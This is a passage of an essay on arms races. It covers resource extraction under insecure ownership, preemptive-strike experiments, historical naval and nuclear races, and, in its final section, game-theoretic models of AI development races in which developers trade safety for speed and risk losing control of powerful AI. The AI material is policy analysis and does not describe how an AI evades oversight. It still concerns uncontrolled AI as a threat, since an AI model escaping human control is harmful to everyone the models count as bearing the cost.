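| **Oil drilling** | 46 per cent more wells a year |
| **Oil production** | 25 per cent more output from a given quantity of known reserves |

Countries with secure ownership therefore kept more of their forests and used more of their oil. Deacon and Bohn (2000) published a later version in the *American Economic Review*, which also concluded that insecure ownership slows resource use in some circumstances.

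An owner whose pumps are already in place has less reason to hold back. If he hears that the government may take the field, it makes sense to pump as much as he can before that happens. Bohn and Deacon found signs of this in Iran, Iraq and Oman, where security of ownership was low and changeable and producers extracted oil faster when it fell. But only seven of the 25 countries they examined showed a clear relationship between security and output, and in the other four of those seven, production slowed when security fell.

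The main results come from comparing different countries, so something else that separates stable democracies from unstable dictatorships, such as access to foreign engineers, might explain part of the difference. Security changed little within most countries, and when Bohn and Deacon allowed for each country's usual level of drilling or output, the link with security was no longer statistically significant. The forest result also weakened when they used a method that gives less influence to extreme cases.

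Still, the distinction helps predict what a frightened party will do. It will hurry to take or buy things it can carry off and keep, such as timber or computer chips. It will hesitate to build something expensive where someone may seize it. A party that fears a rival abroad but trusts its own courts and police has no such reason to hesitate, and may build faster.

### Striking first in the laboratory

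A first strike is like early pumping in that a party acts now to avoid being at another's mercy later. It is hard to tell from wars how often fear is the real motive, since aggressors usually claim to be defending themselves. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) therefore designed a game in which nobody could make money by attacking.

Two strangers each received 1,500 yen and had 60 seconds in which either could press a button. Pressing it cost 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other player and disabled the other player's button. If neither pressed, both kept the full 1,500. A player might still attack out of spite, to finish with 1,400 against the victim's 500, or out of fear that the other was about to press. To separate these motives, the experimenters ran a second version in which only one player had a working button. That player had nothing to fear, so any attack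 would have to come from something like spite. Half of the players attacked when both could, but only one of 26 did when the other player had no working button.

In the game in Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, holding back is better if everyone does it. But suppose a player thinks there is a chance q that the other will attack, and that two players who both attack are equally likely to be first. Holding back is then worth 1,500 − 1,000q and attacking is worth 1,400 − 450q, so attacking is better whenever q is more than about 18 per cent. Half the players did attack, so those who pressed the button out of fear were right to do so, although the thesis describes holding back as clearly the better choice and the fear of attack as unreasonable. This is an assurance game, and the players who attacked reached its bad outcome without wanting anything from each other.

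The same research group repeated the experiment with lower stakes in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017). They gave 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan 1,000 yen each, about nine dollars, and reduced the loss from an attack to 500 yen. By the same arithmetic, attacking now made sense only if the chance of being attacked was above a third.

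| Experiment | Loss if attacked | Attack makes sense if the chance of being attacked is above | Share who attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, both players can attack | 1,000 yen | 18 per cent | 50 per cent of 32 |
| Simunovic and colleagues, only one can attack | 1,000 yen | Never makes sense | 1 of 26 |
| Simunovic and colleagues, players sorted into groups | 1,000 yen | 18 per cent | 30 per cent of 132 |
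| Mifune and colleagues, players sorted into groups | 500 yen | 33 per cent | 19 per cent of 176 |

People attacked less often when they had less to lose, as expected if fear drives attacks. This also fits the finding that making parties less vulnerable reduces the pressure to race. The evidence is only suggestive because the amounts people could lose differed between separate experiments, and Mifune and colleagues called for a single experiment that varies the damage.

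In both group experiments, the experimenters divided people into two camps. In the later one, they grouped people by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Players were about as likely to attack someone from their own camp as someone from the other, and in the 2017 experiment the two rates were identical. Players felt closer to their own group, but this mild sense of "us" and "them" was not enough to make outsiders seem more threatening. Mifune and colleagues suspect that hostility between real groups depends more on a history of conflict.

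After the game, the players in the 2017 experiment answered questions about their motives. Attackers said they had worried more about the other player pressing first, rating their worry 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the other players. Of the 34 attackers, 17 said they would have been happier if both had held back, 12 had no preference, and only five preferred a successful attack. These answers suggest that attackers acted out of fear, but people may give a respectable reason for something they have already done. The one-sided game is better evidence because it did not rely on self-reports, although only 26 people played it.

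Men attacked more often than women in this experiment, 30 per cent against 5 per cent, a difference the earlier experiments had not clearly shown. Mifune and colleagues guessed that women may have needed a greater threat before they were willing to hurt someone, or that men may have been overconfident about pressing the button first. A player who is certain of being faster can count on keeping 900 yen by attacking, so an attack makes sense if the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent instead of 33. Rivals who each think they would win a race to strike are therefore more dangerous to each other than rivals who think their chances are even.

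Other experiments have had mixed results on whether fear leads to defensive aggression. Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, in *What Makes People Go to War*, concluded from a laboratory experiment that a wish to defend oneself motivates both retaliation and pre-emptive attacks between groups. But Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, reported that people in a group version of the game felt intense fear when they faced a possible attack but did not change their behaviour. A much larger experiment by Kashihara and Shimizu, with 1,153 Japanese participants, found no significant increase in defensive behaviour when the opponent was an immigrant, even though many people regard immigrants as a threat.

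The players in these games were mostly students in one country. The sums were small, and the players met once, anonymously, without being able to talk. The games also did not test greed in the usual sense, because an attacker never gained anything. Mifune and colleagues connect the one-sided version with the debate over Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. However, that version does not show that a country could make itself safe by disarming, because a harmless player in the laboratory had no territory or oil that the other could take.

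### Fear of bad years

In a 1992 study of 186 mostly pre-industrial societies, the anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember found that unpredictable disasters that people feared, such as droughts that destroyed their food, predicted war better than chronic shortage did. One explanation is that people who are always short of food learn to live on what they have, while people who expect a disaster but can't tell when it will come take land or food from others in advance. If so, a comfortable society that fears a disaster may be more likely to attack others than a poor one that knows what to expect.

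The study can't establish that fear caused the fighting. Societies that suffer frequent disasters differ from others in many ways, and the researchers had to judge what people feared from descriptions often written by outsiders. A village that loses its harvest may have no market to buy from and no government to ask for help, so the same fear might produce much less fighting in a modern state with trade, insurance and stored food.

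## Fear and restraint in past arms races

Unlike players in a laboratory, who can tell an experimenter what they were afraid of, governments in an arms race often have reasons to hide or exaggerate their fears. But many government files from past arms races are now open, so historians can compare what each side believed about its rival with what the rival was building.

### The Anglo-German naval race

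In 1896 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz described how he expected a war with Britain to go in *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a letter to another admiral. Britain would blockade the North Sea and the Baltic, take Germany's colonies and destroy its trade, and without French help Germany would have to surrender. The best reply he could think of was to send every available vessel up the Thames and shell London, which he admitted would be an act of desperation. The next year he took charge of Germany's Imperial Naval Office and began planning a battle fleet to face Britain's, the largest in the world.

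The letter also shows ambition. Tirpitz wrote that if Germany wanted to "go out into the world", it would run into other countries' interests, and without ships it would always lose out. Germany had just been embarrassed in a quarrel with Britain over the Transvaal, in southern Africa. Tirpitz would have welcomed a bigger embarrassment if it had persuaded parliament to pay for a fleet.

Germany's first navy law, in 1898, provided for 19 battleships, and the military history site Weapons and Warfare puts the cost of the whole programme at 58 million marks a year. A second law in 1900 doubled the number of battleships. Officials in Tirpitz's department made the case for it in a draft memo on protecting Germany from an English attack, published as German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900). They conceded that Germany could never match Britain's overseas bases. But they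 argued that Britain would not risk its home fleet against a German one two-thirds as strong, because it had no army to protect it at home if it lost that fleet. They did not expect Britain to simply build more ships, because it would be too busy replacing old ones and would struggle to find the sailors. According to Seligmann's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016), Tirpitz thought that 60 German battleships would force Britain to have at least 90, more than it could pay for or crew.

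Britain raised its naval budget from about £32 million in 1908 to more than £50 million in 1914 to build the fleet it thought it needed, and introduced new taxes to cover the cost. In *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015), the historian Dirk Bönker counts 45 British dreadnoughts (the new type of large, heavily armed battleship and battle cruiser) in service or under construction when the war began, against 26 German ones. Germany therefore had 58 per cent of Britain's strength, not far below the two-thirds Tirpitz had wanted. It still went to war with Britain, and it had won none of the concessions the fleet was supposed to extract.

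Britain and Germany each feared a surprise attack by the other. Germans worried that the Royal Navy would sink their fleet in harbour, as it had attacked the Danish fleet at Copenhagen in 1807, while British novelists wrote best-sellers about German invasions. The German fear had some basis, since Sir John Fisher, the British navy's professional head, suggested such an attack to the King, although no government adopted the idea.

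#### The scare of 1909

Late in 1908 British intelligence learned that German yards had begun work on battleships not due to start until the following April. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, reasoned that Germany might overtake Britain if these ships were also finished early.

| | Dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
|---|---|
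| German, under the published programme | 13 |
| German, if the early ships finished early | 17 |
| German, in the worst case | 21 |
| British, already planned | 18 |
| German, actual | 10 |

The news alarmed even people who had wanted to spend less on the navy. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible, had made his name cutting budgets and now threatened to resign unless he got more ships. His speech to Parliament in March 1909 shook MPs who had been campaigning for disarmament, according to a contemporary report in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers. The public slogan was "We want eight and we won't wait". The government ordered four ships and made four more conditional on need. By July, as Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy* records, it had undertaken to order all eight.

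The intelligence was correct. Tirpitz admitted in March that he had promised contracts for two ships months ahead of schedule. He said he had done so to get a better price, and that one yard had started early to avoid laying off its workers. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that the ships would therefore be ready sooner. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to finish a large warship, partly because a monopoly supplier delivered armour late and partly because the naval office kept changing the designs. British officers had toured the shipyards and the Krupp gun works and seen how good the equipment was, but these delays were much harder to see.

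Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships early, so nobody in London believed him when he said, truthfully, that they would not be finished early. Fisher wrote that "we must have a large margin against lying". A Foreign Office clerk argued that what the Germans said or intended mattered less than what they could do. The two governments later discussed letting their naval attachés see ships under construction, which might have settled the matter, but they never agreed on terms. The ordinary forecasts were too high as well. In an answer recorded in Hansard's *Two Power Standard Battleship*, McKenna told Parliament he expected the existing German programme to produce 21 dreadnoughts by March 1914, but Germany did not have 21 until after the war had started.

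Some historians doubt that the Admiralty was really afraid of Germany. Nicholas Lambert argued that it was less concerned than many have claimed and used public alarm to get money. Revisionists like him hold that the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia, whose cruisers could attack British trade. Arms makers had an interest in the scare too. Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare* describes how H. H. Mulliner, who managed an ordnance works in Coventry, brought an admiral evidence of Krupp's expansion just as ministers were deciding how many ships to build.

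Seligmann's argument is more convincing, at least for 1909. The Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion since 1905 and had asked for someone "unprejudiced" to confirm Mulliner's claims. One of its senior officers gave the same frightening figures in a private letter to a colleague whom he had no reason to mislead. An internal review still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913, long after Parliament had voted the money. But officers who already distrusted Germany may have found it easy to believe the worst.

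#### The Haldane talks

By 1912 both Britain and Germany had reasons to save money. Britain's Liberal ministers wanted the money for welfare, and Germany's national debt had doubled between 1900 and 1908. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted to isolate France and Russia by improving relations with Britain. In February the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin. Britain asked Germany to accept British naval superiority and slow its warship building. In return, Britain offered to help Germany acquire colonies and to promise not to join an aggressive attack on it.

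Bethmann Hollweg wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a European war. Haldane replied that Britain could not stand by while Germany destroyed France as a great power. Tirpitz offered only to put off the first of his additional ships from 1912 to 1913. In March the German ambassador indicated that Germany might withdraw its new naval bill altogether in return for a suitable political agreement, but the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would not include the word "neutrality" in such an agreement. The talks lapsed, and the bill passed.

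Niall Ferguson, in *The Pity of War* (1998), blames British inflexibility for the failure of the naval talks. Britain was already winning the race and saw little reason to make concessions for a superiority it had. Others blame Tirpitz and the Kaiser, who had the power to block a deal that the chancellor wanted. Bönker thinks the talks never had a chance, since neither side would accept a disadvantage and both governments had made the navy a matter of national pride. I would not call this an assurance game, and neither government seems to have treated it as one.

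Britain wanted to stay ahead and Tirpitz wanted to close the gap, so no level of restraint suited both.

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser proposes asking whether a build-up was the state's best way to become secure. The German fleet does badly on this test because it pushed Britain towards France and Russia and took money from the army that guarded Germany's borders. That suggests ambition more than fear, though not conclusively, since German officials in 1900 did think that Britain could not keep up, and frightened governments also miscalculate. Britain's motive looks much more like fear, since it imported more than half of its food and could have starved if it lost control of the sea.

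The Anglo-German naval race slackened after 1912 because Germany was short of money and more worried about Russia's army than Britain's navy. Reassurance played little part. Grey said in 1914 that the arms race had made war inevitable. Bönker disagrees, but he thinks the naval rivalry left both sides too hostile to see the interests they shared.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The peacemakers of 1919 took Grey's view, according to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, and made disarmament one of the aims of the League of Nations. By then the winners of the war had begun a naval race among themselves. The United States was building 16 battleships and battle cruisers under a 1916 law, and Japan planned a fleet of 16 modern ones. Britain had the largest navy but owed the United States a great deal of money. American officers worried about Britain's alliance with Japan, while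 Japanese officers worried about an American fleet crossing the Pacific.

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building battleships and battle cruisers and scrap 66 of them, which he listed by name. The treaty that followed in February 1922 also covered France and Italy. It capped each country's total tonnage of these ships, limited any one ship to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, banned new ones for ten years.

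| | Tons allowed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | about 1.7 |
| Italy | 175,000 | about 1.7 |

Japan had asked for 70 per cent of the American figure and got 60. Its planners believed that a fleet attacking across an ocean needed to be about 1.5 times the size of the defender's. At 70 per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, too small to attack safely, while at 60 per cent it would be 1.67 times the size, which was enough. American planners made similar calculations and wanted 60 per cent for the same reason. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if pressed.

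In return for accepting the ratio, Japan got a promise from the United States not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and a similar promise from Britain about Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, neither country could easily send a fleet to Japan's home waters, whatever the ratio. In Jervis's terms, the treaty gave the defender an advantage on each side of the Pacific.

Money was the main reason for the agreement. Japan's navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, argued that modern war needed money, that only the United States could lend Japan enough, and that a war with the United States was therefore out of the question. Hughes could not count on Congress to pay for the ships he was offering to scrap. But a shortage of money would not have been enough, because each country was building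 partly in response to the others and none wanted to stop alone. The treaty let them cut spending together. It had no inspectors, but they were hardly necessary for battleships, which took years to build in yards that any visitor could see.

The signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty went on competing in ships that it did not cap, chiefly cruisers just under 10,000 tons. A further treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited those too, and it split the Japanese navy. Many officers thought that the civilian government had overruled them on a matter of national survival. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the next year. Sadao Asada's *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006) describes how officers who opposed the treaties then forced out those who had supported them. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington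 treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size.

Japan's reasons for leaving are disputed. Clark, in a paper on Japanese-American relations between the wars, argues that Japan changed from a security seeker into a greedy state in 1931, when its army seized Manchuria. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) describes officers who had watched the blockade wear Germany down in the First World War and concluded that Japan could not survive a long war without its own coal, iron and oil. On that account, Japan made its conquests partly for security, though this made them no less dangerous to China. A government that can feel safe only by owning its neighbours' resources is very difficult to reassure.

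The Depression left Japan with less money than it had expected in 1922, yet it spent more on arms. Shortage had encouraged restraint while Japan's leaders believed they needed American loans and trade. It became a reason to expand once officers who wanted self-sufficiency took charge. History News Network notes that the 1930s also seemed to refute Grey, since the democracies' failure to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan looked like a cause of the Second World War.

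### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. Scientists who had fled Hitler saw that this might make a bomb possible, and in August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The letter noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. In Britain, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had thought. They reasoned that no shelter would protect against one, so the best defence was to be able to retaliate with a bomb of one's own.

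The result was the Manhattan Project, which employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. The German army had concluded in 1942 that a bomb would not arrive in time to affect the war, and German research stayed small from then on. German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. British officers were secretly recording ten of them in captivity when the news of Hiroshima arrived in August 1945. The physicists were astonished, because they had thought they were ahead.

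In November 1944, an American intelligence mission led by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic bomb and was far from building one. Goudsmit recalled telling an officer that the Americans would now not need to use theirs. The officer replied that if they had such a weapon, they would use it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the work on the atomic bomb because he thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned near the end of that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to go home. Security officers suspected him of being a Soviet spy and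 told him not to explain his reasons to his colleagues. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He wrote that some of those who stayed were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

Groves's remark depends on Rotblat's memory, but Groves testified in 1954 that within weeks of taking over he had regarded Russia as the enemy. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that American leaders used the bomb on Japan largely to impress Moscow. Barton Bernstein replied in the 1970s that Truman inherited an assumption that the bomb was a legitimate weapon to use in the war, and that any influence over the Soviets was a bonus. The planners had discussed a Japanese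 target as early as May 1943, partly because they thought the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode.

Fear of Germany explains why the Manhattan Project began and why it moved so fast, but not why it continued. By the time the fear proved groundless, the project had acquired other purposes, and a great many people's work depended on it. The project also frightened Stalin, who ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima. His scientists tested one in August 1949.

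### The missile gap

When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Americans realised that the same rockets could carry warheads to the United States. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes could photograph only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights ended when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. So analysts had to estimate how many missiles the Soviets could build, much as the Admiralty had done with German ships.

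| Date of US intelligence estimate | Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles in 1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later evidence | about 4 |

The Air Force's own figures were higher than the agreed estimates, and the Army's and Navy's were lower. The September estimate was lower because of new satellite photographs. Khrushchev had been bluffing to cover his weakness, and the bluff frightened the United States into widening its lead. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike.

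John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the missile gap. His government kept building after learning there was no gap, and settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles, well above Eisenhower's plans. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) traces the figure of 1,000 to bargaining between Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, the Air Force and Congress rather than to any calculation of need. Christopher Preble's *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) stresses domestic politics, including the appeal of defence spending as a remedy for unemployment.

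In a 1967 speech, McNamara blamed the arms build-up on fear. He said that the United States had more warheads than it needed because it had planned against the Soviet forces that might appear, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. The Soviets tried to catch up cheaply by putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, and then built about 1,500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1970s.

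The strategist Albert Wohlstetter rejected this view in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). He showed that after the missile gap, American forecasts usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy, and that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen for years. If he was right, exaggerated fear did not drive the whole Cold War competition. But his evidence does not vindicate the estimates of 1957 to 1961, which shaped Kennedy's programme.

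### The INF Treaty and the Soviet cuts

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old missiles aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile, more accurate and carried three warheads. West European governments feared that it could threaten them without threatening the United States, and that the Americans might then stay out of a war. NATO decided in 1979 to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. The 108 Pershing II missiles among them alarmed Soviet leaders most, because they could reach their targets within minutes. The Pershing II's official range was too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet planners did not believe the figure. Gorbachev later wrote that deploying the SS-20 had been a reckless mistake, made under pressure from the Soviet military and its industries.

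Soviet leaders were alarmed enough that their intelligence officers spent the early 1980s looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had been surprised to learn that many Soviet leaders truly feared the United States. He had assumed they knew he had no plans to attack.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and it took effect in June 1988. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, without asking for anything in return, and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

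#### Inspection

Under the treaty, each side could visit the other's missile sites at short notice and station inspectors outside one of the other's factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, for up to 13 years. Soviet governments had refused such inspections for decades. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but when Gorbachev accepted the principle, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American laboratories and contractors, so the United States settled for narrower inspections to protect its own secrets.

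Inspection made the 1987 INF Treaty possible, but it was probably not why Gorbachev wanted the treaty. The right to inspect expired in 2001, as planned, after both sides had finished destroying their missiles. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, Russia denied it, and without inspections the two sides had no agreed way to settle the dispute. The United States withdrew in 2019.

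#### Strain or reassurance

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline drove Soviet policy. Growth had nearly stopped, the military took a far larger share of output than in the West, and the Soviet bloc was cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer. Others say Reagan's military build-up added to the strain. Robert English replied that decline did not determine how Soviet leaders would respond. Gorbachev's rivals saw the same figures, and many preferred to tighten discipline at home. Gorbachev and his advisers had come to believe that Soviet conduct helped cause Western hostility, a belief that had more to do with the security dilemma than with the economy.

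Kydd used the Soviet concessions as the main example for his model of costly signals, arguing that a Soviet Union still bent on expansion would not have made them. The economic explanation weakens that argument a little, since a greedy state might cut its army just to save money. But a poor state that still hoped to dominate Europe is unlikely to have started by removing the tank divisions it would need. Western opinion of Gorbachev changed more after 1988 than in 1985 and 1986, when he was mostly making proposals, as one would expect if his actions persuaded people after his proposals had not.

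The INF Treaty saved the Soviet Union little money because the missiles it banned were a small part of Soviet spending, and Soviet military spending kept growing in Gorbachev's first years in power. Gorbachev seems to have wanted calmer relations because money was short. The West was reassured, so it responded by reducing its own forces instead of pressing its advantage.

### Argentina and Brazil

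Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America since the nineteenth century, and by the 1970s both were under military rule and working on nuclear technology that could lead to a bomb. Neither would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they thought unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. In 1975 Brazil signed an agreement to buy up to eight reactors from West Germany, only one of which has come into service. Its armed forces later began a secret nuclear programme of their own. Argentina began building a secret uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, after the United States restricted its fuel supplies.

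Argentina and Brazil could each see that the other was acquiring the means to build a bomb, but neither built one. In 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that the air force had drilled a deep shaft at a base in the Amazon, apparently suitable for a nuclear test. It is uncertain whether either government ever meant to build a weapon. Jacques Hymans, in *Of Gauchos and Gringos* (2001), argues that Argentina's leaders never wanted one and sought technological independence and prestige. Others point to the shaft and ask why the Brazilian military needed a secret programme if it wanted only electricity and submarines. Ambition seems to have mattered at least as much as fear of the neighbour, and both governments resented the richer countries that were trying to control them.

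Argentina and Brazil opened up to each other in small steps, starting under military rule. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and the next year they agreed to cooperate on nuclear research. Argentina told Brazil's president about its Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant shortly before announcing it in 1983. After both countries returned to civilian government, President Raúl Alfonsín took his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to see the plant in 1987, and Sarney invited him to Brazil's enrichment site the following year. The visits revealed far less than inspections would have, but they personally committed the presidents to cooperation and made it awkward for either country's military to treat the other as an enemy.

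In 1990 Brazil's new president, Fernando Collor, symbolically closed the shaft in the Amazon by throwing in a shovelful of lime. In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed an agreement to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, ABACC, to verify this. Inspectors from each country examine the other's sites. In December the two governments brought in the International Atomic Energy Agency to make its own checks, which reassured other countries that might have suspected the neighbours of covering for each other.

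Economic pressure encouraged the change. Both countries had heavy foreign debts and very high inflation in the 1980s, and Etel Solingen has argued that leaders who wanted foreign investment and open markets had good reason to give up programmes that alarmed lenders. But the first steps came before the market reforms. Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015), which collects participants' recollections, gives more weight to trust between leaders and diplomats. The Falklands War of 1982 also helped, because Brazil gave Argentina diplomatic support and Argentina's defeat discredited the military government that had seen Brazil as a likely enemy.

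The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil was milder than the others in this section, since the two countries had not fought each other since the 1850s and neither had a nuclear weapon to give up. This helps explain why small gestures were enough. Even after opening its sites to Argentina, Brazil screened the centrifuges at its Resende plant from international inspectors in 2004, saying that it needed to protect commercial secrets. Brazil and the inspectors later agreed on a way to check the uranium without seeing the machines in full.

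## What models of an AI race predict

In most models of an AI race, a developer that cuts corners on safety is more likely to finish first, but also more likely to lose control of its system and ruin both itself and its rivals. Naval races did not carry this danger. Because the danger is shared, each developer has a reason to hold back, provided that its own restraint makes a disaster less likely.

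A few models leave out the shared risk. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers advance over many rounds, and those who skip safety measures save money and move faster. They alone bear the risk, so their rivals have much less to fear from their carelessness.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

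A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If all the teams have chosen safety level s and one of them cuts its level by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut makes its own AI more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). If μ is greater than en, they take every precaution.

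More teams make disaster more likely because each is less likely to win at its present safety level, and so has less to lose by lowering it. Greater enmity (e) also raises the risk because teams mind losing more. When μ, the importance of skill relative to skipping precautions, is 1 and e is 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. When μ is 2, two teams take every precaution even if they are bitter enemies.

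If everyone knows everyone's skill and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ, the runner-up can win only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's level, s. Winning this way gives it a payoff of s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gives up if s is Δ/e or less, so the leader sets s at Δ/e. A leader who is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (e = 1) runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster, and one who is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

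There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own skill and the weaker teams take the bigger risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any team's skill** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
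| **Everyone knows everyone's** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest in every column of the table when they know nobody's skill, including their own, but more knowledge isn't always worse. When enmity is low and cutting corners gains a lot, teams that know everyone's skill are safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but reduces it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

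### Pausing or racing

Armstrong's teams can choose any level of safety, but a government considering a moratorium has a cruder choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. Their paper is a preprint that has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The model has four variables:

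- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of the stronger state (the frontrunner) over the weaker one (the laggard).
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. If C is 5, losing control is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, stands for doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint is worth.

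Roussel and colleagues give a pause a safety level of 1 and racing a level of 0.85, so in their model a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is one half if the states are level. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, so a state that was level with its rival wins 82 per cent of the time.

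Suppose the two developers are level and W and C are both 1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win, for an expected value of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer has an 82 per cent chance of a win worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, for an expected value of 0.57. The other entries in this table are calculated the same way, and the last two columns show what changes if W falls to 0.7.

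| Payoff to a state that | W = 1, rival pauses | W = 1, rival races | W = 0.7, rival pauses | W = 0.7, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **pauses** | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| **races** | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

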